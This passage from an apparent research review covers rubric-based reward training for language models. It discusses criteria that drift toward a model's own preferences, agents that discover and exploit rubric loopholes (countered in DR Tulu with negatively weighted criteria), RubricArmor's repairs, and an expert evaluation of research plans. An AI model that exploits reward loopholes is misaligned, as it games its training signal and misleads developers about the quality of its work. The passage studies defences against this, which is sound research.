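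Changing the list of criteria makes it harder to exploit, but the criteria may drift towards the existing preferences of the model that writes them. Mei and colleagues' longer experiment shows that this problem can be severe when one model writes both the answers and the criteria. Rezaei and colleagues' method reduces this risk because the human criteria stay in place and the model that writes new ones doesn't change. The new criteria still reflect o3-mini's judgement of what is better, however, and RubricBench found large differences between models' criteria and people's.

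Developers can also combine the two approaches. Chen and colleagues describe DR Tulu, a deep research agent whose training adds criteria with negative weights as the agent discovers new loopholes. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins and describes another method that leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the model never trains on the same list twice.

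*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) is the only study in this section that reports having people compare a trained model's writing with the untrained model's. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours reviewing research plans by the two models and preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the research goals. A language model had extracted the rubric criteria from published papers, and the experts approved 84% of them.

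Two precautions may have helped. The researchers set a strict length limit because early trials had produced much longer plans. A plan also earned credit for a criterion only if the relevant passage followed seven general guidelines, including that it have no overlooked flaws, so mentioning the right topic wasn't enough. The result shows that training on model-written criteria can produce work that experts prefer, but the experts didn't see plans from a model trained on human-written criteria.
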